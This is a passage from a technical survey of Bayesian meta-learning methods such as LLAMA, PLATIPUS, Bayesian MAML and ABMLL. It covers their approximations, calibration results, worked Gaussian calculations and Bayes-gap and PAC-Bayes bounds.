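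The extra data also raise a problem for the Bayesian interpretation. In the usual hierarchical model, φ affects only the labels, so unlabelled images leave the posterior for φ unchanged. If they improve predictions, they must do so through structure that the model omits, such as the clustering of photographs of the same animal in feature space. A fully Bayesian account would need to model the images as well as the labels.

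*Iterative Amortized Inference*, a 2025 paper with the same title as the one by Marino and colleagues, extends learned updates to whole tasks and presents learned optimisers and in-context learning as cases of one scheme. MAML and learned optimisers are in its parametric category, but MAML learns the starting point, while a learned optimiser learns the update. In-context learning is in the implicit category, which does not use φ.

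The paper's own method processes a task's data in batches of up to 100 examples. At each step, a transformer takes the current φ and a new batch, given as examples, gradients or both, and outputs an improved φ. Training rewards each step's improvement separately and does not differentiate through earlier steps. This avoids SA-VAE's main computational burden, but steps that are each best in isolation may not form the best sequence. The table shows test errors for parametric models that infer linear predictors.

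| Input to the transformer | Regression, 1 step | Regression, 10 steps | ImageNet, 1 step | ImageNet, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 51.3 | 0.5 | 88.5% | 83.4% |
| Examples | 16.3 | 0.3 | 90.8% | 93.2% |
| Both | 25.1 | 0.4 | 96.7% | 92.5% |

More steps usually helped, but part of the gain comes from more data, since ten steps process ten batches. The regression tasks have 100 unknown coefficients, and a single batch of at most 100 examples barely determines them. In few-shot learning the whole support set fits into one batch, so these results are better evidence about large support sets than about the settings where MAML is usually used. For large sets, the scheme also saves computation. A transformer's computation grows with the square of the number of examples it processes together, so processing K batches in sequence takes 1/K of the computation needed for one combined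 batch.

Examples were more informative than gradients in regression, because many datasets produce the same gradient. Gradients worked better on ImageNet tasks, which had up to 100 classes, but all the parametric models did badly. The error of implicit models on these tasks fell from 43.0% with one step to 12.3% with ten.

### A second meaning of "semi-amortised"

*Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (Stevenson, Bürkner and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term "semi-amortised", but for a method that involves no refinement. Its sampler updates some parameters with networks and others with conventional methods. In a hierarchical model, a network draws each group's parameters given that group's data and the current population parameters. A standard sampling step then updates the population parameters, and the sampler repeats both steps. This method amortises only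 some of the variables, whereas SA-VAE first amortises and then optimises the same variables.

SA-VAE's gradient steps can correct the encoder's errors, but this sampler accepts every draw from the network without a check. Stevenson and colleagues prove that if the sampler starts from the true posterior, its error after t rounds is at most t times the networks' average error in one round. They also prove that a small average error does not guarantee a good result in the long run. A network may be inaccurate only for rare values of the population parameters, but the sampler can get stuck at those values and spend most of its time there.

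In a 21,757-parameter model of school mathematics results, the sampler's estimates of the population parameters almost matched those of an exact sampler, though the exact sampler was 10.4 times faster. The networks were useful when the likelihood took a lot of computation to evaluate. In a model of bicycle hire with up to 200 stations, the method was more than three times as efficient as a standard sampler at the higher station counts.

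### Choosing between a better start and more steps

Margossian and Blei suggest checking a trained amortised method by taking a few optimisation steps from the network's output and seeing whether the objective improves. For a meta-learner, this check is worth running on both training tasks and new ones, with the query loss recorded as well. The inner objective must include a prior. MAML's support loss nearly always falls with more steps, so only its query loss is informative.

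If gradient steps greatly improve the objective even on training tasks, the encoder is too small or discards information, and a different form of pooling may fix this with less computation than refinement. If the steps help mainly on new tasks, the encoder has overfitted. Refinement or more training tasks would then help more than a larger encoder, which could worsen the overfitting. If the objective improves but the query loss gets worse, the problem is in the prior, the likelihood or the approximating family, and neither a better starting point nor more steps will fix it.

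A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because progress may appear only after many steps in a high-dimensional problem with many local optima. LEO's results suggest trying the steps in a different space before adding more steps. On 5-shot miniImageNet, taking steps on the weights improved the one-pass model by 1.9 points, and taking them on the codes improved it by 2.9.

A better encoder takes more computation to train but little to use, so it suits applications with many tasks and little time for each. Refinement takes time on every new task. *Step-DAD* (2025), which applies semi-amortised methods to the design of experiments, notes that more frequent refinement generally gives better results, but with diminishing returns. A few steps may be enough if the starting point is good, and *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (2026) combines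 a learned start with a few refinement steps to compute sparse codes. *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) describes ways to reduce the amortisation gap with only one forward pass.

It is safest to train with the number of gradient steps that will be available at test time. SA-VAE gained nothing from extra test-time steps, and in MAML they would weaken the implicit prior.

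## Keeping uncertainty in gradient-based meta-learning

A support set can fit two different rules. Suppose everyone in the positive photographs is smiling and wearing a hat, while no one in the negative ones is doing either. The task may be to recognise smiles or to recognise hats. Because the labels fit both rules, neither a better starting point nor more gradient steps can determine which is intended.

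Ten query photographs show people who smile but wear no hat, so they are either all positive or all negative, with equal probability. A single adapted network can give each photograph the right probability, 0.5, but its fixed parameter vector treats the ten labels as independent. The correct set of labels therefore gets a probability of only 1 in 1,024, a loss of 6.9 nats. A learner that keeps both rules gives it 1 in 2, a loss of 0.7. A network that follows one rule with 99% confidence in each label has an average loss of 23 (author's own calculation). A learner that keeps both rules can also infer that labelling one photograph would settle the other nine, which helps in choosing what to label next.

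### LLAMA: a Gaussian around the adapted parameters

LLAMA, the extension of MAML that Grant and colleagues proposed in 2018, has no connection with the Llama language models. It fits a Gaussian around the parameters that the inner loop reaches, using Laplace's method. This method approximates an integral by the height of its peak times the volume of a Gaussian with the same curvature:

−log p(D | θ) ≈ −log p(D | φ̂) − log p(φ̂ | θ) + ½ log det(H/2π)

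Here φ̂ is the inner loop's output and H is the curvature of the negative log posterior at φ̂. The last term penalises narrow peaks, where only a small range of parameter values explains the data well. The formula is exact for the running example because that example is Gaussian. With φ̂ = 1.5 and H = 4/3, it gives 2.11 for the support point, matching the value calculated earlier.

For a neural network, H is too large to store. LLAMA replaces the likelihood's part of it with the Fisher information matrix, which has no negative curvature, and approximates that matrix with K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and writes each layer's block as a Kronecker product A ⊗ B, where A describes the layer's inputs and B the gradients at its outputs. If A has m rows and B has n, then

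log det(A ⊗ B) = n log det A + m log det B

A middle layer of the miniImageNet network has 576 inputs and 64 outputs per image position. Its full block would have 1.36 billion entries, while the two factors together have about 336,000 (author's own calculation). Even with this saving, training took 9 hours on one graphics card, compared with 5 hours for MAML.

On 5-way, 1-shot miniImageNet, LLAMA scored 49.40 ± 1.83% and MAML 48.70 ± 1.84%. The difference is well within the error bars, so it is no evidence that the Laplace term helped. Both scores are now outdated, as Kim and Hospedales (2024), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Few-Shot Meta Learning*, report 93.1% on the same benchmark for a prototypical network built on a pre-trained vision transformer.

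Grant and colleagues also multiplied log det H by 10⁻⁶, a value they chose by cross-validation, whereas the derivation gives ½. Even if the loss is an average over 75 query images, which would reduce the ½ to 1/150, the derived weight is still nearly 7,000 times larger than the one they used. The log-determinant covers more than 100,000 weights, so the term may still have had some effect, but as a tuned regulariser rather than as part of an approximate marginal likelihood.

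The width of the Gaussian is questionable too. For the prior's part of H, LLAMA used a fixed precision of 0.001 on miniImageNet, which means a variance of 1,000, whereas early stopping implies a variance of about 0.05 in weakly curved directions. Samples from LLAMA's Gaussian would therefore scatter widely wherever the support set leaves the weights undetermined. Grant and colleagues did sample networks in a small regression test, after adapting to ten points from a sine wave. The samples all looked like sine waves, and they varied more when the points came only from the lower part of the wave.

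In the hat-and-smile task, LLAMA would keep whichever rule the inner loop found, because its Gaussian approximation has only one peak. Grant and colleagues suggest a mixture of Gaussians for such cases.

### PLATIPUS: sampling the starting point

PLATIPUS, the probabilistic version of MAML that Finn and colleagues introduced in 2018, samples several starting points and runs the inner loop from each, so the randomness enters before adaptation. In a neural network, different starting points can lead to different rules, so the adapted networks' predictions can differ in ways that no single Gaussian over φ could represent.

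The starting point θ now has a learned mean μ and variance σ². For each training task, with one inner step, the algorithm does the following:

1. Draw a starting point with the help of the query set: θ ~ q = N(μ − γ_q ∇L(μ; Q), v).
2. Adapt it on the support set: φ = θ − α ∇L(θ; S).
3. Compute a distribution of starting points from the support set alone: p = N(μ − γ_p ∇L(μ; S), σ²).
4. Change all the learned quantities so as to reduce L(φ; Q) + β KL(q ‖ p).

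The variance v and the step sizes γ_q and γ_p are learned vectors with one entry per weight. Query labels are unavailable at test time, so PLATIPUS draws θ from p and adapts it as in step 2. The KL term trains p to cover the starting points that suit the query set. Unlike a true prior, p depends on the support set. Finn and colleagues added this dependence to compensate for the crude point estimate of φ, and found that it often improved performance.

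However, the adapted networks do not have the same spread as the posterior. Suppose the starting points come from the running example's prior, with mean 1 and variance 1. One step of size 0.25 turns each θ into 0.75θ + 0.75, so the adapted slopes have the correct mean of 1.5 but a variance of 0.56 instead of 0.75. The variance is too small because gradient descent multiplies it by the square of the starting point's weight, whereas Bayesian updating multiplies it by the weight itself. Raising σ² to 1.33 would correct the variance for one support point. With twenty copies of the point and a mean loss, the adapted variance would still be 0.75, while the exact value is 0.13 (author's own calculation). Finn and colleagues call their variance estimate "relatively impoverished" and warn that it may work less well when some tasks are more ambiguous than others.

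They tested PLATIPUS on an image problem much like the one with hats and smiles. In training, the positive examples were celebrity photographs that shared two attributes. At test time, the positive examples shared three attributes, so any of three pairs could explain them. The experimenters sampled several classifiers and assigned each one to the pair it fitted best. Coverage is the average number of pairs, out of three, that received at least one classifier.

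| 5-shot attribute task | Accuracy | Coverage | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 89.0% | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| MAML with noise added to the gradient | 84.3% | 1.89 | 0.68 |
| PLATIPUS, β = 0.05 | 88.3% | 1.59 | 0.67 |
| PLATIPUS, β = 0.15 | 87.8% | 1.94 | 0.56 |

MAML's coverage is 1 because it produces only one classifier. Adding untrained noise to MAML raises coverage almost as much as PLATIPUS does, so high coverage alone is weak evidence of good inference. Likelihood is more informative, and PLATIPUS with the larger β has clearly better likelihood than MAML with noise, as well as better accuracy.

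In regression, half the tasks were sine waves and half were straight lines, with five noisy points each. The sampled functions were all either lines or sine waves, and they spread out where there were no data. Finn and colleagues then used this spread for active learning, starting from five points in a narrow region. They labelled the inputs where PLATIPUS's samples differed most, and its error fell faster than that of MAML with randomly chosen inputs. They did not compare it with a rule that picks the input farthest from the existing points, which might do just as well without any posterior when the initial points are all close together.

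### Bayesian MAML: particles that repel one another

Bayesian MAML, by Kim and colleagues, keeps M parameter vectors, called particles, and adapts them together. It uses Stein variational gradient descent, which moves each particle by

φₘ ← φₘ + (ε/M) Σⱼ [ k(φⱼ, φₘ) ∇log p(φⱼ | S) + ∇ₖₑᵣ ]

where ∇ₖₑᵣ is the gradient of k(φⱼ, φₘ) with respect to φⱼ. The kernel k is a measure of closeness, equal to 1 for identical particles and near 0 for distant ones. The first term moves each particle towards higher posterior probability, using its neighbours' gradients as well as its own. The second pushes particles apart. With M = 1 there is nothing to repel, and the method reduces to MAML.

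The kernel's width affects how much uncertainty the particles represent. With two particles, the running example's posterior of variance 0.75 and the kernel exp(−(a − b)²/h), the particles settle at equal distances from the mean, with variance (h/4) log(1 + 3/h). This is 0.35 for h = 1 and 0.56 for h = 4, and it approaches 0.75 only when the kernel is very wide (author's own calculation). Kim and colleagues suspect that sensitivity to the kernel explains why ten particles were slightly less accurate than five on miniImageNet.

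Bayesian Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning proposes a "chaser" loss for the outer loop. The particles take n steps on the support set, then s more on the support and query sets together. The outer loop moves the shared starting particles so that the first n steps end closer to where the extra s steps lead, treating the later positions as fixed targets. One step of each kind was enough. The targets are approximate posterior samples rather than the parameters with the lowest query loss, which is meant to stop the starting particles from overfitting the query sets.

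Kim and colleagues compared Bayesian MAML with an ensemble of independently trained MAML models of the same size, a much stronger test than a comparison with one model. Bayesian MAML had lower errors on sine waves of varying frequency, with 5 or 10 points per task and 100 or 1,000 training tasks. It was also more accurate on miniImageNet, and its advantage grew when they cut the number of training tasks from 800,000 to 10,000. In the active learning test, they repeatedly labelled the image for which each method's prediction was most uncertain, from a pool of 20. Bayesian MAML improved more with the added labels, although accuracy fell at first, perhaps because the chosen images were unevenly spread across the classes.

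The explicit prior in these experiments has mean zero, so the learned starting particles affect the result only because adaptation stops early. Kim and Hospedales therefore do not count the method as a hierarchical Bayesian model, though they cite a theoretical comparison of it with MAML.

### Gradient steps on means and variances

Ravi and Beatson (2019), in *Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning*, instead make the prior explicit and use it within each task. The shared parameters are a mean μ_θ and a variance σ_θ² for every weight. The inner loop starts from these values and reduces

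F = E[L(φ; S)] + KL( N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(μ_θ, σ_θ²) )

with φ drawn from N(μ, σ²). Each inner step is

μ ← μ − α ∂F/∂μ

log σ² ← log σ² − α ∂F/∂(log σ²)

These steps use Bayes by Backprop, which writes a sampled weight as μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, so ordinary backpropagation gives the gradients for both μ and σ. This is semi-amortised inference starting from the prior. Because F includes a KL term, extra steps bring the approximation closer to the posterior.

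A few steps may leave the variance too close to the prior's. In the running example, five steps of size 0.25 with exact gradients reach a mean of 1.43 and a variance of 0.86, compared with true values of 1.5 and 0.75. The mean has moved 87% of the way to its true value, but the variance only 56% (author's own calculation). Ravi and Beatson report good uncertainty estimates on few-shot benchmarks and on contextual bandits, problems in which a learner must choose actions while still learning what rewards they bring.

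### The Normal-Inverse-Wishart model

Kim and Hospedales avoid most of this optimisation by approximating each task's loss with a quadratic. They assume that task parameters follow a Gaussian whose mean and covariance are themselves unknown, and describe their uncertainty about both with a Normal-Inverse-Wishart distribution, the standard conjugate choice. Let m̄ be the minimum of the quadratic and A its curvature. The task's posterior is then Gaussian with

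V = (A + P)⁻¹

m = V (A m̄ + P m₀)

where m₀ is the shared mean and P the expected prior precision. With m̄ = 3, A = 1/3, m₀ = 1 and P = 1, these formulas give the running example's posterior exactly. All the matrices are diagonal, so the calculation takes very little time.

Estimating m̄ and A is the harder part. The method runs stochastic gradient descent with added noise and treats the resulting parameters as samples from the posterior under a flat prior. Their mean gives m̄ and their precision gives A. But a few examples leave most directions in a large network's weight space undetermined, and under a flat prior the noise can move the weights arbitrarily far in those directions, so the measured precision there depends on the length of the run as well as the data.

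No gradient has to pass through this run, so the method uses far less memory than MAML. The table compares the five methods' requirements.

| Method | Shape of the posterior | Storage | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLAMA | One full-covariance Gaussian per layer | Two curvature factors per layer | 9 hours, against 5 for MAML |
| PLATIPUS | Samples, possibly around several solutions | Five learned numbers per weight | Four gradients per task, against two for one-step MAML, and one adaptation per sample |
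| Bayesian MAML | M particles, possibly around several solutions | M networks, or M classifiers on shared features | M gradients per step, plus comparisons of all pairs |
| Ravi and Beatson | One diagonal Gaussian | A mean and a variance per weight | Sampled gradients at every step |
| Normal-Inverse-Wishart | One diagonal Gaussian | A mean and a variance per weight, no stored path | Noisy gradient steps, then a formula |

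Sharing features across particles greatly reduces the storage Bayesian MAML needs. Each extra particle then adds only 1,285 parameters in its 5-way image classifier, but the model represents uncertainty only in the last layer.

Kim and Hospedales first tested a hierarchical model on a problem with exact solutions. They used 40 linear regression tasks with three points each, in which the slopes were nearly the same across tasks and the intercept took one of three values. The mean absolute error on new tasks was 2.87 when every task had independent parameters, 3.13 when all tasks shared one set, and 1.28 for the hierarchical model. This result supports the hierarchical model, but the experiment did not test the approximations needed for neural networks.

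For those, they measured expected calibration error (ECE) on miniImageNet. ECE groups predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

They also tried temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number tuned on validation tasks.

| Wide residual network | 1-shot ECE | 1-shot, scaled | 5-shot ECE | 5-shot, scaled |
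|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on S2M2 features | 33.23% | 4.93% | 36.84% | 2.31% |
| MetaQDA, Bayesian in the last layer only | 30.68% | 2.71% | 15.86% | 0.74% |
| Normal-Inverse-Wishart | 10.79% | 2.03% | 7.11% | 0.65% |

The hierarchical model is the best calibrated in every column, but temperature scaling alone gives the plain linear classifier a lower calibration error than the unscaled Bayesian model, with almost no computation. However, a single temperature cannot distinguish an ambiguous task from a clear one, and an average over all tasks does not show this failure.

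Kim and Hospedales also reran earlier methods on the mixture of lines and sine waves. Mean squared error was 0.78 for their model, 0.82 for MAML and 0.92 for PLATIPUS with one inner step. PLATIPUS failed numerically with five steps. All three used a last layer fitted by ridge regression. MAML with an ordinary linear last layer had an error of 1.86, so the last layer affected accuracy far more than the treatment of uncertainty did.

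### Low-rank posteriors for language models

A large language model has too many weights to store a separate mean and variance for each. *Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models…* (Zhang, Snell and Griffiths, 2025) solves this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a pre-trained weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. Their method, ABMLL, uses four such products per layer, two for the mean and log-variance of the shared weights and two for those of the task's weights. Peak memory was only 7.6% higher than with ordinary LoRA.

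They trained on 34 text classification datasets and tested on 15 others, taking five gradient steps on each new dataset. The baselines included Reptile, which moves the shared weights towards each task's adapted weights, and "structured" LoRA, which trains on one task at a time without a shared distribution. The last column of the table gives the ECE a model would have if it had the same accuracy but was always 100% confident (author's calculation).

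| Llama3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 71.6% | 0.318 | 0.284 |
| Structured LoRA | 74.5% | 0.288 | 0.255 |
| Reptile | 73.0% | 0.278 | 0.270 |
| ABMLL | 75.2% | 0.262 | 0.248 |

On Qwen2-7B, ABMLL had the highest accuracy (74.1%, compared with 72.9% for Reptile and 69.6% for structured LoRA) and the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). Its ECE was still higher than it would have been if the model had been certain of every answer, and much of the improvement in ECE reflects fewer errors. None of these models' probabilities are usable without recalibration. ABMLL's advantage was less consistent in other tests. On natural language inference with Llama3-8B, for example, Reptile was about one percentage point more accurate.

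Zhang and colleagues also depart from Bayesian inference by multiplying the KL terms by 10⁻⁸, dropping them altogether when adapting to a new dataset, and predicting with a single sample of the weights instead of an average over samples. The multiplier is less extreme than it looks, because the KL term is summed over the about 1.2 billion weights that LoRA modifies. At one nat per weight, it would still add 12 nats to the loss (author's own calculation). Validation accuracy was 64.5% with a multiplier of 1 and 60.6% with 10⁻¹⁶, so the KL term seems to help during training. At test time, however, the prior affects the result only through the starting point and the small number of steps, as in MAML.

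### Last-layer uncertainty in Alzheimer's prediction

Restricting the posterior to the last layer is a simpler option. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) treats each person as a task. The support set contains the person's past brain scans and disease stages, and the model predicts the stage for another scan. A network generates last-layer weights from the support set in one pass, and a Laplace approximation then adds a Gaussian around them. This takes 1 to 2 seconds per person on a laptop processor.

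The main concern is overconfidence in long-range predictions. With piecewise-linear activations, the logits eventually grow in proportion to the time since the training period, so the softmax puts nearly all the probability on one class. When the last-layer weights have a Gaussian distribution, the standard deviation of the logits grows at the same rate, which keeps the confidence from approaching 100%. In a simulation with ten disease stages, the Laplace step cut long-range expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.64 to 0.39, while accuracy stayed at about 14%.

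Hoffmann and Klein trained on scans from 242 people, taken from 2005 to 2008, and tested on later scans of people with earlier records.

| Test scans | Observations | ECE, point estimate | ECE, Laplace | Negative log-likelihood, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same period as training | 257 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| ADNI3, 2016–2022 | 92 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| ADNI4, from 2022 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.79 |

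The largest improvement is based on only 11 observations. With a sample this small, even a perfectly calibrated model with 70% confidence in every prediction would have an expected ECE of about 0.11, and up to 0.42 if the predictions fell into separate bins (author's own calculation). Neither the F1 score, which balances precision and recall, nor the negative log-likelihood changed. Hoffmann and Klein also set the prior variance using a small fraction of both the in-sample and the out-of-sample data, so the later periods were not entirely new to the model. The simulation is stronger evidence for the method than the patient data.

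### Checking a learner's uncertainty

A conjugate toy problem is the best first test, because its exact posterior is known. We can train the learner on tasks generated from the running example's model, then compare its posterior mean and variance with the exact values on new tasks. The exact posterior variance of the slope is 0.75 after one point at x = 1, 0.375 after five such points and 0.13 after twenty. Across many tasks, the learner's 90% intervals should contain the true slope 90% of the time. The test is worth repeating with a prior that allows only two slopes, because a method limited to one Gaussian can pass the first version and still fail on ambiguous tasks.

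On real tasks, a poor model is less likely to score well on held-out log-likelihood than on calibration error. A model that ignores its input and always predicts the class frequencies can have an ECE near zero, but its likelihood will be poor. The sampled models' probabilities should be averaged before the logarithm is taken, and some groups of query points should be scored jointly, as with the ten photographs above. The comparison should include the point estimate with a tuned temperature and an ensemble of the same size, because either may account for most of the gain.

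Calibration should be measured separately for each number of shots. One test is to tune the temperature and any prior variance at one setting, say five shots, then measure expected calibration error (ECE) at one, five and twenty shots without retuning. If the model is well calibrated only at five shots, this suggests that the amount of uncertainty was set by tuning rather than by inference from the support set. ECE is unreliable on small test sets, so it should be reported with error bars obtained by resampling whole tasks.

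Finally, one can give the learner nested support sets of increasing size and track the variance of its predictions rather than of its weights. On average over tasks, the variance should shrink as shots increase. If it is near zero from the start, the posterior may have collapsed, as it can in one-pass generators. If it stays constant, the learner is probably using the same variance for every task.

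An ambiguous task makes this last test stricter. Adding more photographs of smiling people in hats to the positive class should barely change the disagreement between the two rules, whereas one labelled photograph of a smiling person without a hat should remove most of it. If a learner's variance falls equally in both cases, it depends on the number of examples and not on which rules they exclude.

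## Calculating what a learned prior gains from few examples

A learned prior reduces error by pulling each estimate towards values that were common in earlier tasks. How much it helps depends on how noisy the observations are, how many there are, and how much the tasks differ. In a Gaussian model we can calculate these gains exactly, and most of them come from having a good prior rather than from keeping a full posterior.

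### Five observations of a mean

Suppose each task has an unknown mean φ, and the learner sees five observations of it with noise variance 1. Across tasks, φ has variance 0.25 around a prior mean θ, which the learner already knows accurately from many earlier tasks. (All figures for this example, here and below, are the author's own calculations.)

Without a prior, the best estimate is the average of the five observations, which has an expected squared error of 1/5 = 0.20. The Bayes estimate combines a precision of 5 from the data with a precision of 1/0.25 = 4 from the prior, so it gives the sample mean a weight of 5/9 and θ a weight of 4/9. Its expected squared error is 1/9 ≈ 0.11, so the prior reduces the error as much as four extra observations would.

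Now suppose new tasks are centred 1 unit away from θ, with the same spread as before. The prior then pulls the estimate 4/9 of a unit in the wrong direction, which adds (4/9)² = 0.20 to the squared error. The total squared error is 0.31, which is worse than using no prior.

For noise variance σ², between-task variance τ² and p observations, the prior does more harm than good once the shift δ satisfies

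δ² > τ² + σ²/p

The right-hand side is 0.45 here, so the break-even shift is 0.67. This shift gets smaller with more observations, but so does the possible harm, as the expected squared errors in the table show.

| Observations | Sample mean | Bayes, tasks as expected | Bayes, tasks shifted by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.042 | 0.069 |
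| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0096 | 0.0111 |

With one observation, even the misplaced prior is better than none. With 100, the choice hardly matters.

A learner cannot reliably detect the shift from one new task, because the task's sample mean would be only 1.5 standard deviations from θ on average. Over ten new tasks, the average of the sample means would be 4.7 standard deviations away. A learner that must choose its prior before seeing ten tasks could use a wider one. With a prior variance of 1.25, the error is 0.17 on shifted tasks and 0.15 on unshifted ones. Widening the prior to this variance reduces the average error if more than about a quarter of new tasks are shifted.

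### What averaging over the posterior adds

The Bayes estimate is a single number that a learner can use without keeping a posterior. One-step MAML on a mean loss with step size 5/9 computes exactly this estimate. Averaging over the posterior gives the same mean prediction, and so the same squared error.

The predicted variance does change. The plug-in prediction for a new observation has variance 1, while the posterior predictive has variance 1.11. In a Gaussian model, the expected improvement in log loss is

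½ [r − log(1 + r)]

where r is the posterior variance of the predicted mean divided by the noise variance. With r = 0.11, the improvement is only about 0.003 nats. Replacing the sample mean with the Bayes estimate improves log loss by 0.044 nats, about 15 times as much.

A correct hierarchical model would therefore often predict that adding a posterior to a well-tuned MAML barely changes the score. For the same reason, a good score is weak evidence that a learner represents its uncertainty.

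Averaging gives a larger improvement when r is large. In the running example, with one support point at x = 1 and a query at x = 2, r is 1 and the improvement is 0.15 nats. The improvement is also larger when query points are scored jointly, because they share the same unknown φ. For 15 query points in the five-observation example, the joint improvement is 0.34 nats, about eight times the total when each point is scored separately.

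Nonlinearity also changes the mean prediction. Suppose the posterior for φ is still Gaussian with variance 0.11, but φ is now the frequency of a wave, sin(φx + b), with a known random phase b. At x = 1, plugging in the posterior mean gives an expected squared error of 0.054, and averaging predictions over the posterior gives 0.053. At x = 5, small errors in frequency become large errors in position along the wave, and the expected squared error is 0.75 for the plug-in prediction and 0.47 for averaging. The plug-in prediction is then worse than always predicting zero, which gives 0.50. A fair test of posterior averaging in a neural network should therefore include queries far from the support points.

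### Bayes gap and posterior variance

All these comparisons fit one identity. Let f be the true value at a query point, M(S) a learner's prediction from the support set S, and M_Bayes(S) the posterior mean of f. Then

E[(M − f)²] = E[(M − M_Bayes)²] + E[Var(f | S)]

The cross term vanishes because, once S is fixed, f − M_Bayes averages to zero. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) calls the two terms on the right the Bayes gap and the posterior variance. The Bayes gap is the learner's excess error over the best possible predictor. No learner can reduce the posterior variance, which shrinks only with more examples. *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (Wakayama, 2026) gives the same split for noisy targets, where the second term also includes the noise.

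In the five-observation example, the posterior variance is 0.11 and the sample mean has a Bayes gap of 0.09. When the tasks shift by 1, the old Bayes estimate has a gap of 0.20, because the new task distribution has a different best predictor. For the wave at x = 5, the plug-in prediction has a gap of 0.28. Using a wrong prior and failing to average over the posterior both contribute to the Bayes gap, so its size alone does not identify the cause.

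The identity also shows how closely a network must approximate Bayesian inference to be worth using. The sample mean's Bayes gap shrinks roughly as 1/p², while the posterior variance shrinks as 1/p. At 20 observations the gap is 0.0083, so a network whose outputs typically differ from the Bayes estimate by more than 0.09 would do worse than averaging the observations.

Li and Yang (2026), in *Learning to Infer*, study how much training such accuracy takes. They train networks on simulated datasets with known parameters, so the ideal output is the posterior mean. A generic network that receives the whole dataset as one long vector might need a number of training tasks that grows exponentially with the size of the dataset. Their architecture instead averages encodings of the observations and refines its estimate over several rounds. For models with a fixed number of parameters, they prove that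 the number of tasks this architecture needs grows only polynomially, and almost linearly under stronger smoothness conditions. In logistic regression with small samples, the network had a lower mean squared error than maximum likelihood.

### How the Bayes gap depends on tasks and examples

So far θ has been known. Suppose instead that the learner estimates it by averaging the sample means of N training tasks, each with p observations. The error in θ then adds a Bayes gap of

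(4/9)² × (τ²/N + σ²/(pN))

on a new task with five observations. With one training task of five observations, this is 0.09, which cancels the whole benefit of the prior. Five such tasks bring the total error down to 0.13 and 20 tasks to 0.116, close to the ideal 0.111. The number of tasks matters more than the number of examples in each. A budget of 100 observations gives a gap of 0.004 when spread over 20 tasks, but 0.012 when concentrated in five. These figures assume that the learner knows τ². Having to estimate it too would make small numbers of tasks less useful still.

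Wakayama and Suzuki prove a bound with the same dependence for a much larger class of problems. They consider a network that encodes each example, averages the encodings and passes the average to a second network together with the query. Ignoring logarithmic factors and constants, the expected Bayes gap after training is at most of order

m^(−2s/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

where m is the number of learned features, d is the number of input dimensions plus one, and s, between 0 and 1, measures the smoothness of the Bayes predictor. The first term is the error from approximating the Bayes predictor with m features. The other two come from limited training data. More examples per task can reduce m/(pN) but not 1/N, because extra examples from one task reveal nothing about the range of other tasks.

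With the best choice of m, the bound becomes (pN)^(−2s/(d+2s)) + 1/N. For s = 1 and a single input dimension, halving the first term takes four times as much data. With ten input dimensions it takes about 90 times as much (author's own calculation), so the bound gives little guidance for images.

Several assumptions limit the result:

- The loss is squared error, and both the inputs and the task functions are bounded.
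- New tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, which mixes a finite number of task types.
- Examples within a task are independent, so their order carries no information.
- Changing one of k examples slightly has an effect on the Bayes prediction of order 1/k at most.
- Training finds the network with the lowest training loss in the class.

The architecture is also simpler than a practical transformer because it gives every example the same attention. Like VERSA, it pools by averaging, which can lose the number of examples. With continuous noise, however, a large set of features could in principle preserve that number.

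Wakayama and Suzuki tested the predicted trend on a transformer with the GPT-2 architecture, using a mixture of linear and nonlinear regression tasks whose Bayes predictor they could compute. They varied the number of tasks with 5, 10 or 15 examples per task, and varied the number of examples with 500, 1,000 or 2,000 tasks. A curve containing both pN and N explained 91% of the variation in the Bayes gap, while a curve based on N alone explained 3% and one based on p alone explained 2%. The joint curve has one more adjustable parameter than either alternative, but this is unlikely to account for the difference. The experiment supports the combined dependence on tasks and examples, but not the exact exponents.

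A second theorem, on the posterior variance when there are several types of task, shows that the extra error from not knowing the type falls exponentially with the number of examples, provided that each example favours the true type by some minimum amount on average. At one nat of evidence per example, three examples give odds of about 20 to 1 for the true type. In the experiments, about three examples were often enough to identify the type. A benchmark with very few examples may therefore test mainly whether a learner recognises the type of task, while larger support sets also test how well it learns within that type.

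They also show that a change in the distribution of inputs can increase the Bayes gap at most in proportion to the distance between the old and new distributions. They keep the distribution of tasks fixed, so this bound does not cover the shifted means in the example above.

### Two-level PAC-Bayes bounds

The calculations so far assume that the model is correct. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") doesn't need this assumption and gives guarantees that hold with high probability for any data distribution. The prior can be any distribution chosen before seeing the data, and the posterior need not follow from Bayes' rule. The bound on a learner's error is the learner's training error plus a penalty that grows as the posterior moves away from the prior.

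In meta-learning the prior itself comes from data, which adds a second level. Before training, one fixes a distribution R₀ over possible priors, called a hyper-prior. Training turns it into a hyper-posterior R. For each task i, the learner draws a prior P from R and combines it with the task's data to obtain a posterior qᵢ. Amit and Meir (2017), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, prove that for losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss on a new task is at most the sum of

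average training loss

(1/N) Σᵢ √[ (KL(R ‖ R₀) + E KL(qᵢ ‖ P) + log(2Np/δ)) / (2(p − 1)) ]

√[ (KL(R ‖ R₀) + log(2N/δ)) / (2(N − 1)) ]

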